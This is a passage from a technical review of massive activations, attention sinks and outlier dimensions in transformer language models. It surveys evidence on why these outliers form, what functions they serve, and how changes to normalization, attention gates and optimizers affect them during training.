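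where $C$ is the set of spike dimensions, $\tilde h_i$ is the normalized value in dimension $i$, and $w_i$ holds the head's key weights for that dimension. In LLaMA2-7B the sum has two terms, with $\tilde h_i$ around 55 and 33 in size. These numbers barely change, so the head computes nearly the same key for every spike token in every text, before any rotary rotation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that such keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's key space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B. By the same reasoning, the value is nearly fixed too.

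The head then scores each pair of tokens and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{z_{tj}}}, \qquad z_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

If most tokens' queries point roughly along the fixed key, the spike token gets a high score whatever the text is about. It becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. If 1,000 other tokens have equal scores, a score 8.3 higher than theirs is enough to give the spike token 80 per cent of the attention.

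Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its activations are massive. The attention sink arises because the angle between these keys and the queries is small.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* reports that in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, just after the spikes appear, the queries and keys of spike tokens align in dimensions 58 and 122 of the head. In the usual implementation of Llama, these two dimensions form a rotary pair that turns by only about a sixth of a circle over 4,096 tokens, so a query anywhere in the text can stay roughly aligned with the first token's key. This fits Jonasson's finding that outliers in queries and keys mostly occur in slowly rotating pairs.

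Not every head has a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that only in sink heads do the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to other keys. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of one head of each kind, which is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

Their training experiments are more convincing. They trained Llama-style 7-billion-parameter models with different head sizes and counted a head as having a sink if one token in the first half of the text received more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. The share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1 per cent at 8 dimensions per head to 46.0 per cent at 128. Larger heads also increase the attention blocks' total capacity, but when the researchers compensated by using fewer heads, the share still rose from 11.0 to 46.0 per cent. We would expect this if a sink needs enough room in the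 key space to keep its key apart from the others.

### Attention weights that must sum to one

Such a target is useful because softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special marker that opens the text. Of the tokens they plotted, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so attending to the marker adds very little to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues also found unusually short value vectors on the first token, and An and colleagues found them on spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B.

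We can separate the sink's contribution from everything else. Let $\bar y_t$ be what the head would return for token $t$ if it ignored the sink and rescaled its other weights to sum to one. Its actual output is

$$y_t = a_{ts}\,v_s + (1-a_{ts})\,\bar y_t ,$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value. If $v_s$ is close to zero, the sink works as a volume control. A sink weight of 0.95 reduces the contribution from all other tokens to a twentieth of its full strength. The key is fixed, but the query isn't, so a head can set this volume separately for each token.

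### Bias or scaling

Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasize the first term, $a_{ts}v_s$. They describe massive activations as a way to give attention an implicit bias, a vector that the head adds regardless of the text. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they found that spike tokens make a nearly identical contribution to the attention output of every token that receives it. When they gave small GPT-2 models an explicit learned key and value in each head, massive activations did not form.

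The second result does not isolate the effect of the bias, because an extra key inside the softmax also takes attention away from the real tokens, which changes both terms of the equation. An and colleagues separated the two effects by training five GPT-2 models with different versions of attention.

| Version of attention | Adds a bias | Scales what other tokens contribute | Outliers form |
|---|---|---|---|
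| Standard | no | no | yes |
| Fixed learned vector added to the output | yes | no | yes |
| Learned vector added with a weight that depends on the context | yes | no | yes |
| Learned key and value inside the softmax | yes | yes | no |
| Output multiplied by a factor that depends on the context | no | yes | no |

The third and fourth versions can add the same kind of bias. Of the two, only the fourth reduces the weights on real tokens and prevents outliers. The fifth also prevents outliers, but without a bias. An and colleagues conclude that outliers serve as context-dependent scaling factors. In LLaMA2-7B, sinks receive 20 to 95 per cent of the attention, depending on the head and token, so the scaling does vary.

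Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a similar result with their much larger models by multiplying attention outputs by learned gates. In the standard model, 46.0 per cent of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. One gate per head, computed from the current hidden state, reduced these figures to 6.4 per cent and 186 without changing the perplexity. With constant gates, 41.3 per cent of heads still had a sink and the largest activation was 1,884. Gates that depended only on the token's position did little better. The model therefore forms far fewer sinks when it has another way to adjust each head to the context.

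This is compatible with spikes whose values hardly change from text to text. The spikes supply a fixed reference point, and the queries determine how strongly each head uses it.

### Over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues ask why so many heads should be nearly inactive in the first place. Their answer is that attention adds weighted averages of tokens to one another, and if enough layers do this, the tokens' vectors become too similar to be useful. They call this over-mixing. They measure it by how much a small change in token $i$'s starting vector affects token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers, and derive the bound

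$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar a^{(\ell)} .$$

Each path goes from token $i$ to token $j$ in $L$ steps, $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight for step $\ell$ (summed over heads, with a term for the skip connection), and $C$ is a constant. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention to it cannot pass on a change made to any later token. A sink therefore lowers the bound. The bound can grow larger in deeper models and longer texts, so the theory predicts stronger sinks there.

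Meta's Llama 3.1 models fit the prediction about size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46.0 per cent of heads gave the opening marker more than 80 per cent of their attention, compared with 73.5 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78.3 per cent in the 405-billion model. To test the effect of text length, the researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained with contexts of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained with longer contexts.

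Their most direct test is less persuasive because it may partly reflect how a malfunctioning model behaves. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced how far the change spread. It spread much further without the opening marker, but removing the marker can break a model that has always seen it. When they trained their own small models with a marker always in first position, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

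Li, however, provides evidence that the sinks' attention pattern alone worsens over-mixing. He multiplied together GPT-2's average attention matrices from all 12 layers, ignoring skip connections and values, and compared the product with one from shuffled matrices that had no sinks. The first token displaced the other tokens' content sooner in the real product. If sinks protect against over-mixing, they must do so through their short value vectors and the skip connections. Li found no collapse when he included skip connections.

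### Short-range attention

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. They observed that, apart from the sink itself, sink heads mostly attend to tokens close to the query. To test this, they trained models in which only some positions counted towards the loss.

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
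| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 30,634 |

Including longer contexts made little difference, but excluding short ones nearly eliminated sinks. Over-mixing should be worst in long texts, so this result is hard to reconcile with it. Barbero and colleagues' models had few sinks only at lengths shorter than those in the table, and the models were far smaller, so the two teams' results conflict less than they seem to.

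The measurement has a problem, though, because the researchers counted sinks in texts of 64 tokens. A model trained only on predictions after position 1,024 never had to predict anything that early, so its attention there may differ from its attention at the positions where it learned to predict. The huge spikes in most of these models are another reason for caution, since they suggest that the models still process at least one token differently from the rest.

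In the equation for $y_t$, a sink reduces the weights on nearby and distant tokens by the same factor, so it cannot make a head prefer nearby tokens. When distant text is unhelpful, though, a sink can reduce the output of a whole head that attends to distant tokens, which leaves the local heads with more influence on the sum. This fits Sun, Canziani and colleagues' description of sinks as adjusting the balance between heads better than the idea that sinks shorten the range of a single head.

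### Large activations and small gradients

None of these functions explains why spikes reach the thousands, since doubling both spikes of the first token in the example above would still give values of 55.1 and 32.5 after RMSNorm. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in the backward pass of training. The backward pass works back from the loss to compute its gradient with respect to each intermediate vector, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in that vector. These gradients determine how training updates the weights.

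Attention passes gradients back along the same routes by which it passes values forward. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the sink's value is

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t .$$

A sink therefore collects gradients from almost every later token. Suppose each of 2,048 tokens gives the sink half its attention. The sum would be 1,024 times as long as a single $g_t$ if all the $g_t$ were identical, and about 23 times as long if they were unrelated. In the models Chen and colleagues tested, which included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient on the first token, measured at the input to each attention block, was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

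On its way back into the residual stream, the gradient passes through RMSNorm. Write $r$ for the root mean square of the input $x$, so that the output is $y_i = \gamma_i x_i / r$. Since $r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2$, we have $\partial r/\partial x_j = x_j/(dr)$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\gamma_i}{r}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^2}\right),$$

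where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. If $g$ is the gradient at the output, the gradient at the input is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)(\gamma \odot g), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\nabla_x L\| \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{r}\,\|g\| .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along $x$, which cannot lengthen the gradient. The remaining factor is $1/r$. It appears because RMSNorm responds to relative changes, so adding 1 to a coordinate has a hundredth of the effect if the whole vector is a hundred times longer.

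For the first spike token in LLaMA2-7B, $r$ is about 47.6. For an ordinary hidden state with a median magnitude of 0.2, $r$ is about 0.3 if the values follow a bell curve. RMSNorm thus shrinks gradients about 160 times more at the spike token, enough to offset a gradient sink of the size Chen and colleagues measured. They argue that massive activations develop during training to regulate this excess gradient.

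To test this, they trained models in which short value vectors pass back much weaker gradients. Attention sinks have short value vectors, so the change affects them most. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the excess gradient on the first token fell from about 40 times the average of its neighbours to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. The change also shrank the value vectors, so the researchers trained another model in which only the gradients changed, and the massive activations shrank there too.

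This is good causal evidence that gradients on the value path affect how large spikes become. It doesn't fully establish the regulator account, because training minimizes the loss, which doesn't penalize large gradients. The derivation suggests one way regulation could arise. The gradient that comes back through RMSNorm is perpendicular to $x$, so a small step against it makes $x$ slightly longer. Strong gradients could therefore lengthen the sink's vector until the factor $1/r$ weakens them. But training changes weights rather than hidden states, and the skip connection also carries a gradient, so this needs a direct test.

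McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the $1/r$ relation by zeroing large dimensions of the sink token one at a time. The product of the gradient's length and $r$ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. However, zeroing the largest dimension changed $r$ by only about 5 per cent, so the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient had not responded. The experiment does illustrate that the damping depends on the whole vector's length, not on any one dimension. They also point out that the bound gives only the size $r$ must reach to keep gradients below a given level, and doesn't explain why growth stops. They attribute the stop to weight decay, a standard training rule that steadily shrinks the weights.

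*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) shows that a gate on the attention output weakens both the sink's effect on the output and the gradients that flow back to the sink. In the paper's training runs, gated models had weaker sinks, smaller value gradients on the first token and a less dominant first-token vector. This fits the gradient account, but all three changed together, so the runs can't show which caused which.

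### Where BERT's outliers come from

In BERT, normalization creates the outliers instead of converting them. In dimension 381 of BERT-base's layer 11, for example, LayerNorm turns a standardized value $z$ into $0.185z + 1.234$. As $z$ goes from −2 to 2, the output goes only from 0.86 to 1.60, so the dimension has a similar positive value on nearly every token. With average parameters, the output would go from −1.67 to 1.59. A large weight, like those of dimension 308 in several later layers, magnifies the differences between tokens.

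In a pre-norm decoder, a feed-forward block creates the massive activation, and normalization then shrinks every other value in the vector. BERT's outliers are too small to have much of this effect. Zhao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 5 for dimension 308. Adding a value of that size to a 768-dimensional vector whose other values are around 0.6 raises the root mean square only from 0.60 to 0.63, which would shrink the other dimensions and the gradients by about 4 per cent. Near-constant normalized vectors and gradient damping therefore cannot explain BERT's outliers.

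BERT has attention sinks, the vertical bars that disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues zeroed its outlier dimensions, so outliers and sinks are connected in BERT too, but the connection must work differently.

### Which comes first, spike or sink

In a trained decoder, spikes usually appear before attention sinks. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* notes that attention concentrates on spike tokens in the layers after the spikes appear. When Li clamped Llama-3-8B's three spike dimensions, the sink disappeared. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which use LayerNorm, he found that the sink does not depend on spike dimensions in the same way. Gemma's apostrophe head is another exception because its sink appears in the first layer, before any feed-forward block has run.

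The order could be reversed during training. If Chen and colleagues are right, the sink forms first, its gradients build up, and the spike grows in response. Their modified models kept their sinks with much smaller spikes, but sinks may still need spikes, because normalization lets a spike of a few hundred fix the key almost as well as one of several thousand. Models trained with other forms of normalization are a better test of whether sinks need spikes. There could also be a feedback loop, in which a weak sink promotes a spike and the spike then makes the sink's key more reliable.

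One result fits poorly with both this account and An and colleagues' scaling account. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites earlier work on a version of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. This lets the attention weights sum to less than one, so a head can reduce its output without a sink. The sinks disappeared, as expected, but the massive activations remained. If spikes existed only to provide scaling or to damp the gradients of a sink, they should have disappeared too.

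The timelines are too coarse to show whether spikes or sinks form first. Kim and colleagues describe concentrated attention, large value gradients and a dominant first-token vector as emerging together. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the three dimensions with spikes at the end of training became the three largest at about step 4,000. Li found that the damping effect of sinks in the same model reached half its final strength at 8.4 billion tokens, also about step 4,000. These measurements show when the pattern became established, but they don't date the first spike or the first sink.

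## The by-product view, and attempts to train without outliers

The best evidence for the by-product view comes from training models from scratch with changes to the standard recipe. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models this way, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, changing one thing at a time.

### Changing the normalization

In a pre-norm model, a block can add a value of any size to the residual stream, because nothing normalizes its output. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at that point:

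$$x \leftarrow x + \text{RMSNorm}(F(\text{RMSNorm}(x))).$$

With 4,096 dimensions, one block can then add at most 64 to any coordinate, multiplied by the learned weight there. A variant applies input normalization only to the queries and keys. A third design, DynamicTanh, drops RMSNorm and treats each dimension separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x)_j = \gamma_j \tanh(\alpha x_j) + \beta_j .$$

Because tanh levels off at 1, its output for a huge value is hardly larger than for a moderately large one. A huge value also no longer shrinks the other dimensions.

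| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |

All three altered models have slightly lower perplexity than the standard one, and their largest activations are 86 to 98 per cent smaller. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations are an artefact of the pre-norm design, which lets large values accumulate.

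The table's DynamicTanh model is better evidence than its sandwich model on whether attention sinks need spikes. It has the most sinks of the four models, even though a large value in it cannot suppress the rest of the vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it still uses the first token as a sink, but they do not explain how. The sandwich model is poor evidence because 520 is still large enough to dominate a hidden state. If the other 4,095 values have size 1, RMSNorm turns 520 into 63.5 and the others into 0.12.

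Across all the experiments, the size of the largest activation is a poor indicator of the model's quality. Among runs with a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1, the largest activation ranges from 92 in the query-key variant to 42,365 in one of the models trained only on predictions late in the text.

Changing the feed-forward block made less difference. With the older GELU design instead of SwiGLU, perplexity stayed at 10.1 and the largest activation was 3,369. Replacing each feed-forward block with a single linear layer reduced the largest activation to 688 but raised perplexity to 12.5. Replacing it with more attention reduced the largest activation to 637 and raised perplexity to 10.8. In those last two models, the large values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step. Spikes can therefore form without SwiGLU, although it produces them efficiently.

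### Giving attention heads another way to do nothing

Other researchers changed attention instead. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed that outliers arise because attention heads sometimes need to add nothing to the stream. As Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) summarize the argument in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, a head leaves the stream almost unchanged by putting its attention on an unimportant token and pushing its weights on all the others towards zero.

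Softmax makes this expensive. Suppose a head wants 1,000 other tokens to receive a total weight of only $\varepsilon$. If they all have the same score, the sink's score must exceed theirs by

$$\ln\frac{1000\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 9.9 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 13.8 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3, and no finite score gives a weight of exactly zero, so training can keep rewarding larger scores and the larger activations that produce them.

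Bondarenko and his co-authors therefore used a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and then clips them to the range from 0 to 1, so that a finite score can give a weight of exactly zero. According to a follow-up, *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024), the original version did not work for pre-training decoders, but a modified version did.

The learned keys and values that prevented massive activations in Sun, Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2 let the model direct attention outside the text. That model performed as well as a standard GPT-2, and its largest values grew gradually from layer to layer. A third GPT-2, with a spare token at the start of every input, performed equally well but still developed massive activations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which have learned sinks, provide some evidence at a much larger scale. *A Unified View of Attention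 and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no massive activations on these models' tokens.

Gates are a more direct solution. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied attention outputs by learned factors that depend on the current token, so a head could switch itself off. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports their results for a model with 15 billion parameters. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared one gate, activations still fell, but the first token received 30.1 per cent of the attention.

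Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same split in their 7-billion-parameter models. With a separate gate for each channel of the attention output, 4.5 per cent of heads had a sink, the largest activation was 202 and perplexity was 10.0. A single gate per token also reduced the largest activation, to 316, but 31.2 per cent of heads still had a sink.

Adding a gate is not always enough. Rizwan and colleagues trained models with only about a million parameters and found that a gate reduced attention on the first token from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent. The researchers call this result inconclusive because the three ungated runs ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent. Their gates stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large model, presumably because training was short.

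The training objective had a clearer effect in the same small models. When the loss covered only the answer to a question instead of every token, attention on the first token fell to 4.9 per cent and the average largest activation fell from 74.9 to 26.2. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent. But a model could score 25 per cent by returning any of the values in its input, so neither version had learned the task well.

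### Changing the optimizer

The optimizer plausibly explains why outliers line up with single coordinates. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history, so its result depends on the coordinate system. Ordinary gradient descent would reach the same model if we rotated the coordinates, trained, and rotated back. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) derives this difference mathematically for a simple factored model. Elhage and colleagues, who had also ruled out rounding errors, tentatively attributed the alignment to Adam. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024) by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimizer. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so zero for a bell curve) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent.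 Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

That slowness makes gradient descent impractical for large models. Park and colleagues used Muon, a faster optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They also gave RMSNorm a single learned weight shared by all dimensions, and added learned matrices next to the embedding and unembedding matrices to spread out any large values. The table shows 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns give average scores on ten benchmarks, first at the usual precision and then with weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits.

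| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Score | Score in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 | 11.7 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, both design changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Changing the optimizer alone hardly helped. With only one of the two design changes, excess kurtosis was 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change. This fits Caples and Neuhaus's result if any one of several causes is enough to produce outliers. In that case, removing Adam from most of the network would still leave normalization weights and embeddings that can favour particular coordinates.

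Park and colleagues then trained the full design on a trillion tokens, and excess kurtosis stayed low throughout. They found no activation more than 6 standard deviations from the mean, though many heads still had attention sinks.

This is the strongest case for the by-product view, because the model is reasonably large, the training run is long and no gate replaces the outliers. But low kurtosis mainly shows that no coordinate stands out, and Elhage and colleagues achieved that just by rotating an ordinary model's hidden states. A model with low kurtosis could in principle still keep a fixed reference vector for its sinks, spread over many coordinates.

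### Models that need a substitute

The main reply to the by-product view comes from Qiu, Huang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team. They argue that outliers rescale the rest of the vector, and that a model performs worse if it loses them without gaining another way to rescale it. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
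|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 100 or 10 | | training diverged |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh, gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
| DynamicTanh, gated attention and a gate after DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
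| Gated attention, learned scaling before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

DynamicTanh does badly here, with a perplexity of about 9.2 (a loss of 2.216), compared with 7.1 for the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, found that it did not reduce quality.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain much of this conflict. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used an even lower base rate, 0.0003. Both designs may train equally well at such a low rate, while RMSNorm can also use much larger steps. This is a conjecture, because learning rates are not strictly comparable between training set-ups. If it is right, DynamicTanh makes training less stable rather than making the finished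 model less capable.

Adding gates nearly removes the penalty. With both kinds of gate, the DynamicTanh model's largest activation is 53 and its loss is within 0.005 of the standard model's. Clipping at 10 ruins the standard model but raises the loss by only 0.003 when attention has gates. So outliers seem to matter most when attention has no other way to adjust its output.

A bounded version of SwiGLU follows the same pattern. By itself, it reduces the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raises the loss by 0.011. In a model with both attention gates and gates after RMSNorm, it lowers the loss by 0.003.

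### Outliers that move into the weights

Many of the outliers that Qiu, Huang and colleagues study are large on nearly all tokens, unlike massive activations. They call these dimensions residual sinks. In one of their larger models, with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 is always large, but its learned RMSNorm weight falls as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most dimensions. The next block therefore receives almost nothing from dimension 304 itself. Its main effect is to shrink the other dimensions, because it raises the root mean square that RMSNorm divides them by.

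We can see what this achieves with a little algebra. Let $a$ be the outlier's value and $r$ the length of the rest of the vector. Ignoring the other learned weights, the rest leaves RMSNorm with length

$$\sqrt d\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}} .$$

Without an outlier, this length is always $\sqrt d$, regardless of the vector's original length. If $a$ is much larger than $r$, it is approximately $\sqrt d\, r/a$, so doubling $r$ roughly doubles the length. Even a constant outlier can therefore be useful, because it partly disables normalization and preserves differences in length between tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues prove a related upper bound, but they say they do not know why models need the rescaling.

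Their learned scaling before RMSNorm shows how an outlier can disappear from the stream without its effect disappearing. The design multiplies each dimension by a learned weight $\lambda_j$ before computing the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x).$$

In the trained model, dimension 1326 has $\lambda_j = 7.19$, and its weight after normalization is only 0.06. Scaling by $\lambda_j$ enlarges an ordinary value, normalization then shrinks the other values because of it, and the small weight almost removes it. Measuring only the residual stream would therefore wrongly suggest that the model's outliers were largely gone.

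The gate after RMSNorm is closer to a true replacement because it scales the normalized vector directly. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79. The gain seems to come from having a separate gate for each dimension rather than from shrinking the outliers. When the researchers used one gate for the whole vector, outliers shrank about as much, but performance stayed close to the original.

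Residual sinks also remain after some of the changes that remove massive activations. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention, is only 38.5, but dimension 1572 still has larger values than all the others across tokens. GPT-OSS has residual sinks too. The evidence that a model can work without massive activations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can work without any outlier dimensions.

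### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula tested a different explanation, that outliers form because the residual stream has to serve both as working memory and as the place from which the model reads its answer. He split it into a scratch stream $D$, which blocks can write to and erase from, and a protected stream $C$, which they can only add to. By the end of training, the unembedding matrix reads only $C$. After each block, the model updates $C$ by

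$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell),$$

where $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map.

Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and matched them for validation loss. In the table, the outlier ratio is the average size of the largest dimension divided by that of the median dimension. The start-token figure is the largest dimension's size on the first token divided by its size over all tokens.

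| Stream, 290-million-parameter models | Outlier ratio | Start-token figure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard stream with query-key normalization | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream $C$, stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream developed an outlier that was smaller than the standard model's but much more concentrated on the first token. The same happened at 160 million parameters. Making the penalty on writing to $C$ six times stronger made the outlier even more concentrated, and raised the share of layers in which the same dimension was the largest from 58 to 96 per cent. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its answer, and that massive activations are therefore probably functional.

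The update rule suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the protected stream inherits its outlier from the scratch stream. The protected stream is a weighted sum of copies of the scratch stream, and $P$ starts as the identity, so all dimensions are copied at first. The outliers in $C$ and $D$ are both in dimension 22, as we would expect if $C$ had inherited its outlier. The scratch stream still feeds ordinary softmax attention through RMSNorm, and other researchers blame these two components for outliers. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a conflict between scratchpad and answer causes outliers, but it does not test the other versions of the by-product view.

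The standard model is also a poor example of massive activations, because its main outlier is about as large on the first token as elsewhere (its start-token figure is 1.01). Vemula acknowledges that the models are small, that their outliers are modest and that he trained only one of each kind.

### Growth during training and weight decay

Two studies seem to conflict on how weight decay affects massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned it off, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.4. But the subtitle of McClendon and colleagues' October 2026 paper includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth", which suggests that weight decay makes these activations larger.

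Their results show the opposite, and agree with the 7-billion-parameter run. They trained a 51-million-parameter model and found that massive activations grow, peak and then decline. Stronger weight decay made the peak earlier and lower. Without weight decay, the activations did not peak within the training run.

They explain the peak as a balance. Let $m$ be the size of the activation, and assume that it is proportional to the size of the weights that write it. Weight decay pulls those weights down in proportion to $\lambda m$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay. If the optimizer's upward push weakens as $c/m$ for some constant $c$, growth stops when

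$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{c/\lambda} .$$

Cutting weight decay to a quarter should therefore double the peak, and with no decay the two forces never balance. The measured peaks do scale roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, but McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/m$ because it reproduces that scaling, so the agreement is not independent evidence for that form.

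The balance also doesn't explain the decline after the peak. At the standard setting, the weights that write the massive activation kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Weight decay seems to cause a more general decline. When the researchers continued training from near the peak, the median size of all activations fell by 11 per cent with weight decay, even at a constant learning rate, but kept rising without weight decay. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate.

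Larger models show a similar decline. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard design on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, its largest activation fell to 1,848, while perplexity improved to 9.5 and the share of heads with a sink rose to 63.3 per cent. In Qiu, Huang and colleagues' 24.6-billion-parameter baseline, outliers grew quickly at first and then shrank as the learning rate fell.

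As training goes on, a few dimensions come to dominate the sink token's vector. In Pythia-410m, the top three accounted for 55 per cent of the vector's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 per cent at the end. Chance determines which dimensions dominate. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of the model trained from different random seeds, and no two shared any of their top three dimensions.

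Training also maintains the large values, which is harder to explain if they are just leftovers. When the researchers zeroed the weights that write the massive activation in the 51-million-parameter model and resumed training, the activation grew back. When they made it too large at a stage of training when it was shrinking, further training removed 73 per cent of the resulting excess in the vector's root mean square. When they produced the same excess by enlarging the 16 largest dimensions together, training removed 71 per cent, so it seems to regulate the vector's overall size rather than any one dimension.

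This does not settle whether the large values help the model. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that support these dimensions are far too weak to overcome weight decay until Adam rescales them. An optimizer could therefore maintain large values that do very little to reduce the loss.

### What equal perplexity shows

When a model with small activations predicts as well as a standard one, it shows that transformers don't need large activations to predict well. But the standard model may still use its large activations, as a manual car uses its clutch pedal even though an automatic drives well without one.

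The most successful designs for training without outliers also give the model another way to do what outliers do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard sinks as a learned substitute for gates, and they call the link between sinks and spikes an incidental result of the architecture. Both can be true, because a model may use a mechanism that its design happens to make available.

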